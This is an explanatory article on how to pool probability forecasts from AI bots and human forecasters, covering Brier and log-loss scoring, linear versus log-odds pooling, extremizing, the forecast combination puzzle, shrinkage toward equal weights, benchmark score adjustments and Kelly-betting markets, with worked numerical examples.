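# Weighting AI forecasters by track record or equally

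## What does combining forecasts mean, and why does averaging help?

Forecast combination, or opinion pooling, means turning several probabilities for the same event into one, a problem that is older than AI. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami. Three equally trustworthy weather models put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%.

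AI has multiplied the number of available forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, counted 274 bots (AI agents that search for evidence and submit probabilities) in one tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A *forecaster* is any source of probabilities, whether a person, an AI model or a bot, and a *pool* is the single forecast made by combining several. How much each forecaster counts in the pool can matter a good deal. In that tournament, all 274 bots together trailed a team of human professionals by 12.08 points per question, while the top ten bots trailed by only 0.26.

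### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it does not. Lower is better. Anyone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion. (Some writers, Neyman among them, add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all of these figures.)

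Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. The same forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 if it does not. Log loss rises much faster than the Brier score as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. If a forecaster moves from 0.99 to 0.999 on an event that then fails to happen, its Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, but its log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. A forecast of exactly 1 would have an infinite log loss.

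Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Not every scoring rule is proper. Neyman considers paying forecasters the probability they put on the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain can expect 0.54 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming that sun is certain.

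### The mean, the log-odds mean and the median

Suppose forecasters A, B and C answer two questions. On question 1 they give probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the event happens. On question 2 they give 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the event does not happen.

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities, p̄ = w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N, with weights that add up to 1. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces it at least to Stone in 1961. With equal weights, the pool gives (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.567 on question 1 and (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.433 on question 2. Both forecasts are 0.433 from the actual outcome, so each has a Brier score of 0.188 and a log loss of 0.568.

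The *log-odds pool* instead averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. On question 1 the three log-odds are 1.386, 0.405 and −0.847. Their mean is 0.315, which corresponds to a probability of 0.578. The *median* is the middle forecast, which is 0.6 on question 1 and 0.4 on question 2.

| | Question 1 (yes) | Question 2 (no) | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
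|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.265 | 0.714 |
| Forecaster B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| Forecaster C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.714 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.568 |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 0.578 | 0.422 | 0.178 | 0.548 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.511 |

The choice of pool makes little difference with forecasts this moderate, but a large one when a forecaster is nearly certain. If C had given 0.01 on question 1 instead of 0.3, the median would have stayed at 0.6, but the linear pool would have dropped to 0.47 and the log-odds pool to 0.28. The linear pool is more vulnerable than the log-odds pool to timid answers, such as the 0.5 that a crashed bot may return by default. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calculates that when one run in five crashes and the others agree on about 0.95, the linear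 pool loses about nine percentage points and the log-odds pool only about four.

Whether near-certainty deserves that much influence depends on where it comes from. Neyman argues for it with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, finds nothing, and splits almost all the probability between beds 2 and 3. The other looks under bed 2, finds nothing, and does the same for beds 1 and 3. Together, the two searches make it almost certain that the monster is under bed 3, but the linear pool gives that bed only about 50%. A log-odds pool across the three beds gives it 94.6%.

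*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the log-odds pool with an example of three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Applying the log-odds pool to each outcome as a separate yes/no question gives each one 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then an outcome's probability depends on whether the question had two possible answers or three. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities directly, avoids both problems.

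### Why the average beats its typical member

For the linear pool and the Brier score, the benefit of averaging follows from a short piece of algebra. Write o for the outcome and p̄ for the equal-weight average. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts:

pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − o)

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term is 2(p̄ − o) times the average of (pᵢ − p̄), and that average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. This leaves

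average of (pᵢ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − o)²

and therefore

**pool's Brier score = members' average Brier score − spread of the forecasts**

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. On question 1 the members score 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, which averages 0.230. The spread is 0.042, and 0.230 − 0.042 = 0.188, as before.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) states the identity for AI forecasters and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it for neural networks in 1994. The identity also holds for unequal weights, provided that all three averages use the same weights, as the proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) shows.

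The spread cannot be negative, so the pool never does worse than its members do on average. The gain also doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone can compute it from the forecasts before the event. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same for a family of scores that includes the Brier score. On log loss, which is outside that family, the linear pool still does at least as well as its members do on average, but it is the log-odds pool whose gain doesn't depend on the outcome. On question 1, the members' average log loss is 0.646 and the log-odds pool's is 0.548. The difference of 0.098 would have been the same had the event not happened. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, derive a general rule for matching pools to scores, which pairs the linear pool with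 the Brier score and the log-odds pool with log loss. Using a pool with a score it isn't paired with can break the guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that the identity fails for squared loss with any combiner other than the mean.

The equal-weight pool is guaranteed to score better than its *average* member, but an individual forecaster can still beat it. Forecaster B, for example, has a mean Brier score of 0.160, compared with the pool's 0.188. The pool does guarantee a better expected score than picking a forecaster at random. Before the first question resolves, a user with no other information about A, B and C has no better way to choose among them, because B's advantage is visible only afterwards.

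More spread among forecasters improves the pool's score only if their average skill is held fixed. If a fourth forecaster who gives 0 on question 1 joins the pool, the spread rises from 0.042 to 0.092, but the members' average score worsens by more, from 0.230 to 0.423, so the pool's score worsens from 0.188 to 0.331.

### Extremizing

An average of forecasts always falls within their range, but the right answer sometimes falls outside it. Neyman shows this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two forecasters must give the probability that the next flip lands heads. Each has seen one earlier flip land heads and has therefore moved from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is correct. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the correct answer is 3/4. The mean, the median and the log-odds pool are 2/3 in both cases.

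The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which pushes the pooled probability away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1, most often by multiplying its log-odds by a factor d greater than 1. (Strictly, the push should be away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which need not be 0.5.) If the two forecasters saw separate flips, the right d is about 1.58, and adding up their evidence in full, with d = 2, would overshoot to 4/5. If both saw the same flip, the right d is 1. The push should be harder when the forecasters' information overlaps less, but the overlap can't be determined from the forecasts alone, since both cases produce the same pair of numbers.

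Krüger reaches a similar conclusion from the spread of the members' forecasts. Suppose each member's Brier score is, on average, what its own probabilities imply. A pool at p̄ implies an expected Brier score of p̄(1 − p̄), which is higher than the members' average expected score by exactly the spread. Its actual score is lower, and so better, than their average by the same amount. The pool is therefore underconfident, because its actual score is on average better than its expected score by twice the spread. This argument assumes that the members judge their own accuracy realistically. When they are overconfident, as the review *Forecast combinations* notes, plain averaging can improve calibration, and pushing the average further toward 0 or 1 may undo that improvement.

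Evidence from human forecasters mostly favours extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a one-parameter formula to more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used pooling methods. According to Neyman, they got good results with log-odds weights that add up to 2 rather than 1, which is equivalent to d = 2 when the starting point is 0.5. Teams of superforecasters, people selected for outstanding tournament records, are an exception. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), their average often needs little or no extremizing because members know a great deal individually and share what they know.

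LLMs may be closer to the superforecasters in this respect. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that applying d = √3 (about 1.73) to the mean forecast of an LLM ensemble slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Overlapping information would explain the result, but a single test with a factor fixed in advance cannot rule out that a smaller factor would help.

### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

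Overlap also limits what a larger crowd can achieve. Suppose that N forecasters have errors pᵢ − o that average out to zero over many questions, all with the same variance s², and that any two of them have error correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

whereas N fully independent forecasters would achieve s²/N. Equating the two gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

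**N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)**

For ten forecasters with r = 0.5 this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The formula has a ceiling of 1/r, which a crowd approaches quickly:

| Error correlation r | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 274 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Statisticians have known the general result for decades. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, wrote that the upper bounds on that precision and value "tend to be remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and the last four together added only 0.22 of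 a judge.

The 0.77 in the table is a mean correlation between the errors of actual forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured it by putting 568 resolved yes/no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from rival companies. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds. The models are now old and had no search tools, but the number is hard to interpret for a more basic reason, which is that the error pᵢ − o includes the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two perfect forecasters, each reporting the true probability every time, would make identical errors and have r = 1. A high correlation can therefore mean that forecasters share the same blind spots, or that they have all got close to what anyone could know in advance, and N_eff does not separate the two. N_eff can still be used to estimate how much another forecaster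 of the same kind would add.

The formula also treats all N forecasters as interchangeable, but A and B seem to differ, judging by their two answers so far. Three rules handle such differences in different ways. Equal weighting gives each forecaster a weight of 1/N regardless of its past results. Under wealth weighting, the forecasters bet against one another, and each one's weight is proportional to the money it holds after the earlier questions. Multiplicative weights, a learning rule, multiplies each forecaster's weight after every question by a factor that shrinks as its latest loss grows.

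## When do past results justify unequal weights?

After two questions forecaster B has the best record of the three, so a user might well want B to count for more. Economists have studied that choice since 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast. In theory those weights can never do worse than equal weights, but weights that researchers estimated from past data have often done worse than the plain average. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) points out that Bates and Granger had already noticed this, and Robert Clemen's 1989 literature review came to the same view. The name *forecast combination puzzle* comes from James Stock and Mark Watson, who in 2004 described a "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" (quoted in *Corrected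 Forecast Combinations*, 2026).

Most of this evidence concerns forecasts of quantities such as GDP growth and inflation, not yes/no events. The algebra also applies to yes/no forecasts, because the Brier score is a squared error too.

### The two-forecaster case

Take two forecasters with errors e₁ = p₁ − o and e₂ = p₂ − o. Suppose that each error averages out to zero over many questions, so that its variance (σ₁² or σ₂²) is also that forecaster's expected Brier score, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If forecaster 1 has weight w and forecaster 2 has weight 1 − w, the pool's expected Brier score is

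V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is the optimal weight:

**w∗ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂**

D is the variance of e₁ − e₂. The outcome cancels out of that difference, so D measures how far apart the two forecasts tend to be. It is also the coefficient on w² in the parabola, which means that any other weight costs

V(w) − V(w∗) = (w − w∗)² × D

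Equal weights therefore lose (w∗ − ½)² × D. A user who doesn't know w∗ has to estimate it, and the estimate, ŵ, depends on which questions happened to come up. If ŵ is right on average, the user's expected loss is var(ŵ) × D. Unequal weights are then better only when var(ŵ) is smaller than (w∗ − ½)².

How noisy is ŵ? Choosing the weight that would have minimised the pool's squared error on T past questions amounts to a regression with one coefficient, and the standard formula gives var(ŵ) ≈ V(w∗)/(T × D). The loss from estimating is then about V(w∗)/T. Setting this equal to the loss from equal weights and simplifying gives the break-even number of resolved questions:

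**T₀ = 4σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)²**

Two cases both have an error correlation of 0.9. The error standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.44 in the first and 0.40 and 0.41 in the second.

| | 0.40 and 0.44 | 0.40 and 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier scores of the two | 0.160 and 0.194 | 0.160 and 0.168 |
| D | 0.0368 | 0.0329 |
| Optimal weight on the better one | 0.957 | 0.623 |
| Pool's Brier score, optimal weight | 0.1599 | 0.1553 |
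| Pool's Brier score, equal weights | 0.1676 | 0.1558 |
| Loss from equal weights | 0.0077 | 0.0005 |
| Loss from estimating, after 100 questions | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Break-even number of questions | about 21 | about 310 |

Noise in the estimated weights reduces accuracy by the same amount in both cases, but the possible gain from unequal weights is fifteen times larger in the first. In that case, the best mixture gives the weaker forecaster almost no weight, and the equal-weight pool does worse than the better forecaster alone. In the second case, the equal-weight pool beats both of its members and comes within 0.0005 of the best possible mixture, so a user who estimates weights from 100 resolved questions will on average make the pool worse.

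Because the formula squares the gap in Brier scores, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. A lower error correlation also raises the break-even point, because averaging helps more when errors differ. At the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured among three LLMs, the two cases would need about 45 and 670 questions.

The derivation assumes that neither forecaster leans systematically high or low, that skill is the same on past and future questions, and that the past questions are independent of one another. It also makes the weights add up to 1. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that this convention is used because it guarantees an unbiased pool when every member is unbiased. The weights can still be negative. When the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller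 standard deviation to the larger, the optimal weight on the weaker forecaster is below zero. With standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.45 and a correlation of 0.9, it is about −0.05.

### Why the estimated optimum loses

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the whole puzzle to noise in the estimated weights. They supported this with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's datasets, where the average's advantage was too small to matter in practice. For anyone who still wants unequal weights, they recommend ignoring the correlations between errors and making each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's mean squared error. In the first case above, that rule gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.548 instead of 0.957. It captures only about a fifth of the available gain, but it requires far less estimation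 and cannot produce a negative weight.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) proved this explanation as a theorem in *The forecast combination puzzle*. Their formula for weights estimated independently of the new forecasts contains the same extra term as above, var(ŵ) × D. Usually, though, the weights and the forecasts come from the same data. The pool may then be biased even though no member is, and the "optimal" pool is not guaranteed to beat its own members. They also simulated two forecasts of a time series a million times, with 30 past observations for estimating the weight. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance about 3–4% larger than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better than the other, the error variance was up to about 15% smaller.

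Noise can explain the puzzle, though, only if the possible gain from unequal weights is also small, and Elliott and Liao examine how small it is. They took real GDP forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019 and formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common. On data not used to fit the weights, simple averaging beat the fitted weights in about half of the groups. It did this well because the forecasters' error variances were similar and their errors were positively correlated in every pair.

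Elliott and Liao then drew random sets of correlations that fit this pattern, with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In the vast majority of draws, averaging did less than 5% worse than the true optimal weights. Estimating weights for m forecasters from T past observations increases the error by at least about (m − 1)/T, as a fraction of V(w∗). With m = 2, this matches the V(w∗)/T of the two-forecaster case. For seven forecasters and 100 observations, the increase is 6%, more than the possible gain over averaging in nearly all draws. With 200 observations, it still exceeds the possible gain in about 90% of draws.

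As a rule of thumb for larger pools, estimated weights catch up with equal ones after roughly (m − 1)/g resolved questions, where m is the number of forecasters and g is the proportional gain from perfect weights. If perfect weights would improve a ten-member pool by 2%, this takes about 9/0.02 = 450 questions.

Estimated weights sometimes do better than equal weights. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) beat equal weights by 10–20% or more on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters by trimming the estimated weights at a threshold chosen from the data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* makes poorly performing optimal weights competitive by correcting the predictable part of the pool's errors. Both methods start with estimated weights and then correct for their flaws, so they are better evidence against equal weighting than for using optimal weights without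 correction.

### Shrinking toward equal weights

A user does not have to choose between ½ and ŵ. *Shrinkage* starts from equal weights and moves only part of the way to the estimate. Call the fraction of the distance k, so that the weight is ½ + k(ŵ − ½). The expected loss is then

D × [(1 − k)²(w∗ − ½)² + k² var(ŵ)]

and the k that minimises it has a simple form:

**k = T / (T + T₀)**

With no track record, k is 0 and the weights are equal. At the break-even point, k is ½ and the shrunk weight loses half as much as either equal weights or the unshrunk estimate. With 100 resolved questions, k is 0.83 in the first worked case and 0.24 in the second. If the estimates are accurate, the better forecaster gets a weight of about 0.88 in the first case and about 0.53 in the second. As long as the assumptions hold, some shrinkage toward equal weights is always better on average than none.

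But T₀ depends on the true variances and correlation, which nobody knows, so in practice k must also be estimated from data. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate optimal weights on one stretch of data, then use a second stretch to decide how far to shrink them. They tested the method on forecasts of the US stock market's return above Treasury bills, made from 13 economic and financial predictors over 1996–2019. One month ahead, the method shrank the weights almost completely and explained up to 5.41% of the variation in returns, even in tests where equal weights and estimated optimal weights each did worse than forecasting the historical average. At horizons of 12 and 24 months, refined versions of the optimal weights did best. The one-month gains were smaller when Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024.

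Feng and colleagues also give an exact condition for equal weights to be optimal. The sum of a forecaster's error variance and its error covariances with all the others must be the same for every forecaster. Forecasters can meet this condition even if they differ a good deal in whose errors theirs resemble, which is one reason equal weights are so hard to beat.

Shrinkage works less well when many forecasters are near-copies of one another. Elliott and Liao simulated two pools of eight forecasters. In the first, two forecasters had independent errors and the other six made almost identical forecasts that added nothing to those two. In the second, they drew the correlations at random. They gave each method 100 past observations and tested the average, the estimated optimum, shrinkage, and their own method, which searches every subset of at least three forecasters and averages the forecasts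 in the subset with the best past record.

| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Two useful forecasters, six near-copies | Random correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 1.735 | 1.407 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.614 | 1.490 |
| Shrinkage | 1.702 | 1.406 |
| Average of the best past subset | 1.530 | 1.448 |
| True optimum | 1.500 | 1.385 |

In the random pool, shrinkage matched the average and the other methods did worse. In the pool with copies, the average was the worst of the four methods because six copies had three quarters of the weight. An AI pool can easily resemble the pool with copies if several bots run on the same underlying model. Dropping or merging the duplicates fixes this, and users can often identify them from how the bots are built, without a track record.

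### Scores on unequal questions

The break-even numbers count independent questions that both forecasters answered. AI track records seldom look like that.

A raw Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b, the long-run frequency of "yes" for that kind of question, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. The paper gives an example with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and scores 0.25 on the coin flips, averaging about 0.125. Another does no better than the base rate on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips, averaging about 0.1. The second ranks higher on average Brier score, though many users would value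 the first one's skill more.

The problem is worse when forecasters choose their questions, because their average scores then depend partly on which ones they chose. *An IRT forecasting model* addresses this with item response theory, a method used in designing school exams, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each forecaster together. A simpler remedy is to compare two forecasters only on the questions both answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of models this way and calculates an interval for each difference by randomly resampling the questions many times.

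ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, cannot rely on shared questions, because it has scored new models on new questions every two weeks since 2024. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are generated automatically from data series such as stock prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the solution, a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*. In the notation of *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, it is

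adjusted score = Brier score − γᵢ + γ̄

where γᵢ is the estimated difficulty of question i and γ̄ is the average difficulty. For questions from prediction platforms, γᵢ is the market's own Brier score. For the automatically generated ones, ForecastBench fits a statistical model in which every score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, so a question counts as hard if forecasters who do well elsewhere do badly on it.

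Suppose model X scores 0.16 on questions of difficulty 0.20, model Y scores 0.06 on questions of difficulty 0.05, and the average difficulty is 0.125. Y's raw score is much better, but after adjusting for difficulty, X is ahead with 0.085 to Y's 0.135.

The adjustment helps. In the institute's simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). But the adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it isn't. When the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so a forecaster who gets questions that are hard for the market receives a little too much credit.

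Since March 2026 ForecastBench has published the result as a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √score), on which 50 is the score for always answering 0.5 and 100 is perfect. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, gave the superforecasters 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9, which correspond to adjusted Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103. Anyone who wants to set weights from these figures should take them all from the same day. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and yet their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. The average difficulty of the question pool had risen, and the index depends on that average. (By August the leading AI system stood above them, at 76.6.)

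Adjusted scores also don't provide the correlation between two forecasters' errors, which the formula for w∗ requires. Measuring that correlation requires shared questions. GPT-4.5, the top model in late 2025, had none in common with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues compared them through a chain of intermediate models. That leaves the rule that Smith and Wallis recommend anyway, which sets weights in proportion to one over the squared error. With squared errors of 0.086 and 0.103, the better forecaster gets a weight of 0.545.

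### Correlated questions

Fifteen questions about whether mpox will reach fifteen different countries are not fifteen separate tests of skill, since one outbreak could settle most of them. In 2024 Metaculus proposed to give such questions less weight in its AI tournaments. An independent question counts as 1. A repeated question counts as ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, each one counts as

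log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions therefore count as 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball tournament count as about six. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly a matter of judgment. In its third-quarter tournament of 2024, roughly 40% of the questions had full weight and the rest had between 0.4 and 0.6.

This means a useful record takes longer to build. If each question asked counts as about 0.7 effective questions, the break-even points rise from 21 and 310 questions to roughly 30 and 440.

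The rankings changed considerably when Metaculus applied the weights. One of its own bots rose from 13th to 6th, mainly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as one and a half. Another bot, with more than 100 scored questions, fell from 18th to 36th. The choice of opponent and questions affected the rankings just as much. A bot called mf-bot-3 ranked 40th among the bots but first in a head-to-head comparison with the human professionals. Part of the reason was a question about a music award, on which it gave a 1% chance to an outcome that happened. The professionals had not answered that question, so it didn't count in the head-to-head.

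That first place was not secure either. After 47 effective questions, the 95% interval for mf-bot-3's average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points. Weights based on either leaderboard at that stage would mostly have reflected luck.

### Slow answers and short-lived models

Many of the most interesting questions take years to resolve. Of the 90 market questions that ForecastBench gave the superforecasters in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores forecasts against the current crowd forecast instead of the real outcome (ForecastBench, 2025, machine learning conference slides), so part of a model's record measures agreement with the crowd.

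Early records are also unstable. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a model to its leaderboard, and even then, according to Dominus, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there. It ranks newer models on a preliminary board that uses only the automatically generated questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the comparison, but the reversal is a matter of record. The first questions to resolve are also the short-term ones, so a weight learned early may be of little use for forecasts about next year.

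By the time a record is long enough to justify unequal weights, the model may be obsolete. GPT-4.5 led the AI models on ForecastBench in October 2025. By March 2026 the leaders were a Cassi ensemble and Grok 4.20, and by August a newer Cassi entry had overtaken both. Bastani and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models' Brier score was improving by about 0.016 a year, or 0.008 in six months. The two forecasters in the second worked case also differ by 0.008, and it takes about 310 independent questions to exploit that gap. A team that asks ten questions of its own each month would need more than two and a half years to collect that many. The first case needs only 21 questions, or about two months, so a short record can still justify cutting the weight of a clearly bad forecaster.

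Replacing a model also breaks the assumption of stable skill, and with it the case for using a long track record. A user can carry the old model's record over to its successor, which assumes the two are equally good, or start again from T = 0, where the shrinkage formula gives equal weights. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) offers a third option for pools whose membership changes. It bases the weights on both past accuracy and the members' current forecasts, so a new member can be judged before any of its questions resolve.

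## How does a betting market weight its traders by past success?

A betting market can weight forecasters by past success without a person to collect scores, fit a formula and decide how far to trust the result. Forecasters who win their bets have more money to bet on their next forecasts, so those forecasts move the price further.

Traders in a betting market usually buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $0.60, a trader who puts the event at 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract. A trader who puts it at 50% would rather pay $0.40 for a contract that pays $1 if the event does *not* happen. The market clears at the price where traders want equal numbers of the two contracts, and that price can serve as the pool's probability. Each trader's weight in that probability depends on how much they stake.

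### The Kelly rule

A trader who cares only about expected profit should stake everything whenever the price looks wrong, but over many questions that strategy almost certainly ends in bankruptcy. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

Let p be the trader's probability, m the market price and f the fraction of its wealth that it stakes on the event. Each dollar it owns buys f/m contracts, so that dollar becomes 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. The expected logarithm is

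p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

and it is highest at

**f = (p − m) / (1 − m)**

If p is below m, the trader bets against the event instead, and the fraction is (m − p)/m. Substituting either fraction into the wealth formulas shows that the trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. A Kelly trader therefore gains money exactly when it assigned the actual outcome a higher probability than the market price implied.

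### Why the price is a wealth-weighted average

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what price results when every trader bets this way. Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the money in the market. A buyer stakes wᵢ(pᵢ − m)/(1 − m) and pays m per contract, so it buys

wᵢ(pᵢ − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts. For a trader on the other side the same expression is negative and counts the contracts it sells. The market clears when purchases and sales cancel, that is, when these numbers add up to zero. The factor m(1 − m) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − m) = 0. Because the shares add up to 1,

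**m = w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N**

This is the linear pool, with wealth shares as the weights. The derivation assumes that traders take the price as given and don't treat it as evidence about what other traders know.

If a Kelly trader i holds a share wᵢ of the market's wealth and gives an event probability pᵢ, its share becomes wᵢpᵢ/m when the event happens, where m is the market price. This is Bayes' rule, with wᵢ as the prior probability that forecaster i is the right one to believe and wᵢpᵢ/m as the updated probability. Multiplicative weights gives the same update with log loss and a learning rate of 1. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about a repeated event. After 10 yeses in 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated around the traders who believed in a probability of about 2/3, so the price had followed the evidence even though no trader had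 changed its beliefs.

### Two questions with A, B and C

Give the three forecasters from the earlier example $100 each. On question 1 the price is their plain average, 0.567.

| | Probability | Stake | Wealth after the yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | $53.85 for | $141.18 | 8/17 |
| B | 0.6 | $7.69 for | $105.88 | 6/17 |
| C | 0.3 | $47.06 against | $52.94 | 3/17 |

On question 2 the price is (8 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2)/17 = 0.506, compared with 0.433 under equal weights. The event does not happen, so the Brier score is 0.256 for the market and 0.188 for the equal-weight pool. A had almost half the weight when it made its worst forecast, because of its success on question 1. Its loss on question 2 then corrects this, leaving A, B and C with shares of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

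Two questions are too few to settle which rule is better, but they show how quickly a Kelly market reacts. One result raised A's weight by 41%, whereas the shrinkage formula would hardly move the weights of similar forecasters before hundreds of questions had resolved. Shrinkage estimates the best mixture of forecasters, while Bayes' rule on wealth shares is used to find the one forecaster that is right, on the assumption that there is one.

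### How far behind the best trader can the market fall?

After T questions, trader i's share is its starting share multiplied by all of its gains and losses. Each factor is the probability that the trader gave to what happened divided by the probability that the price gave to it. Write L for the market's total log loss and Lᵢ for the trader's. The product of the factors is then e^(L − Lᵢ), and

share after T questions = wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

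No share can exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives the guarantee that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove:

**L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)**

In the example, the market's total log loss is 1.273 and B's is 1.022, a gap of 0.251. The bound on this gap for a trader who starts with a third of the money is ln 3 = 1.099. For a market of 274 bots that start with equal money, the bound is 5.6 nats, or 0.056 per question over 100 questions and 0.0056 over 1,000. The break-even formulas for estimated weights required stable skill and independent questions, but the proof of this bound requires neither.

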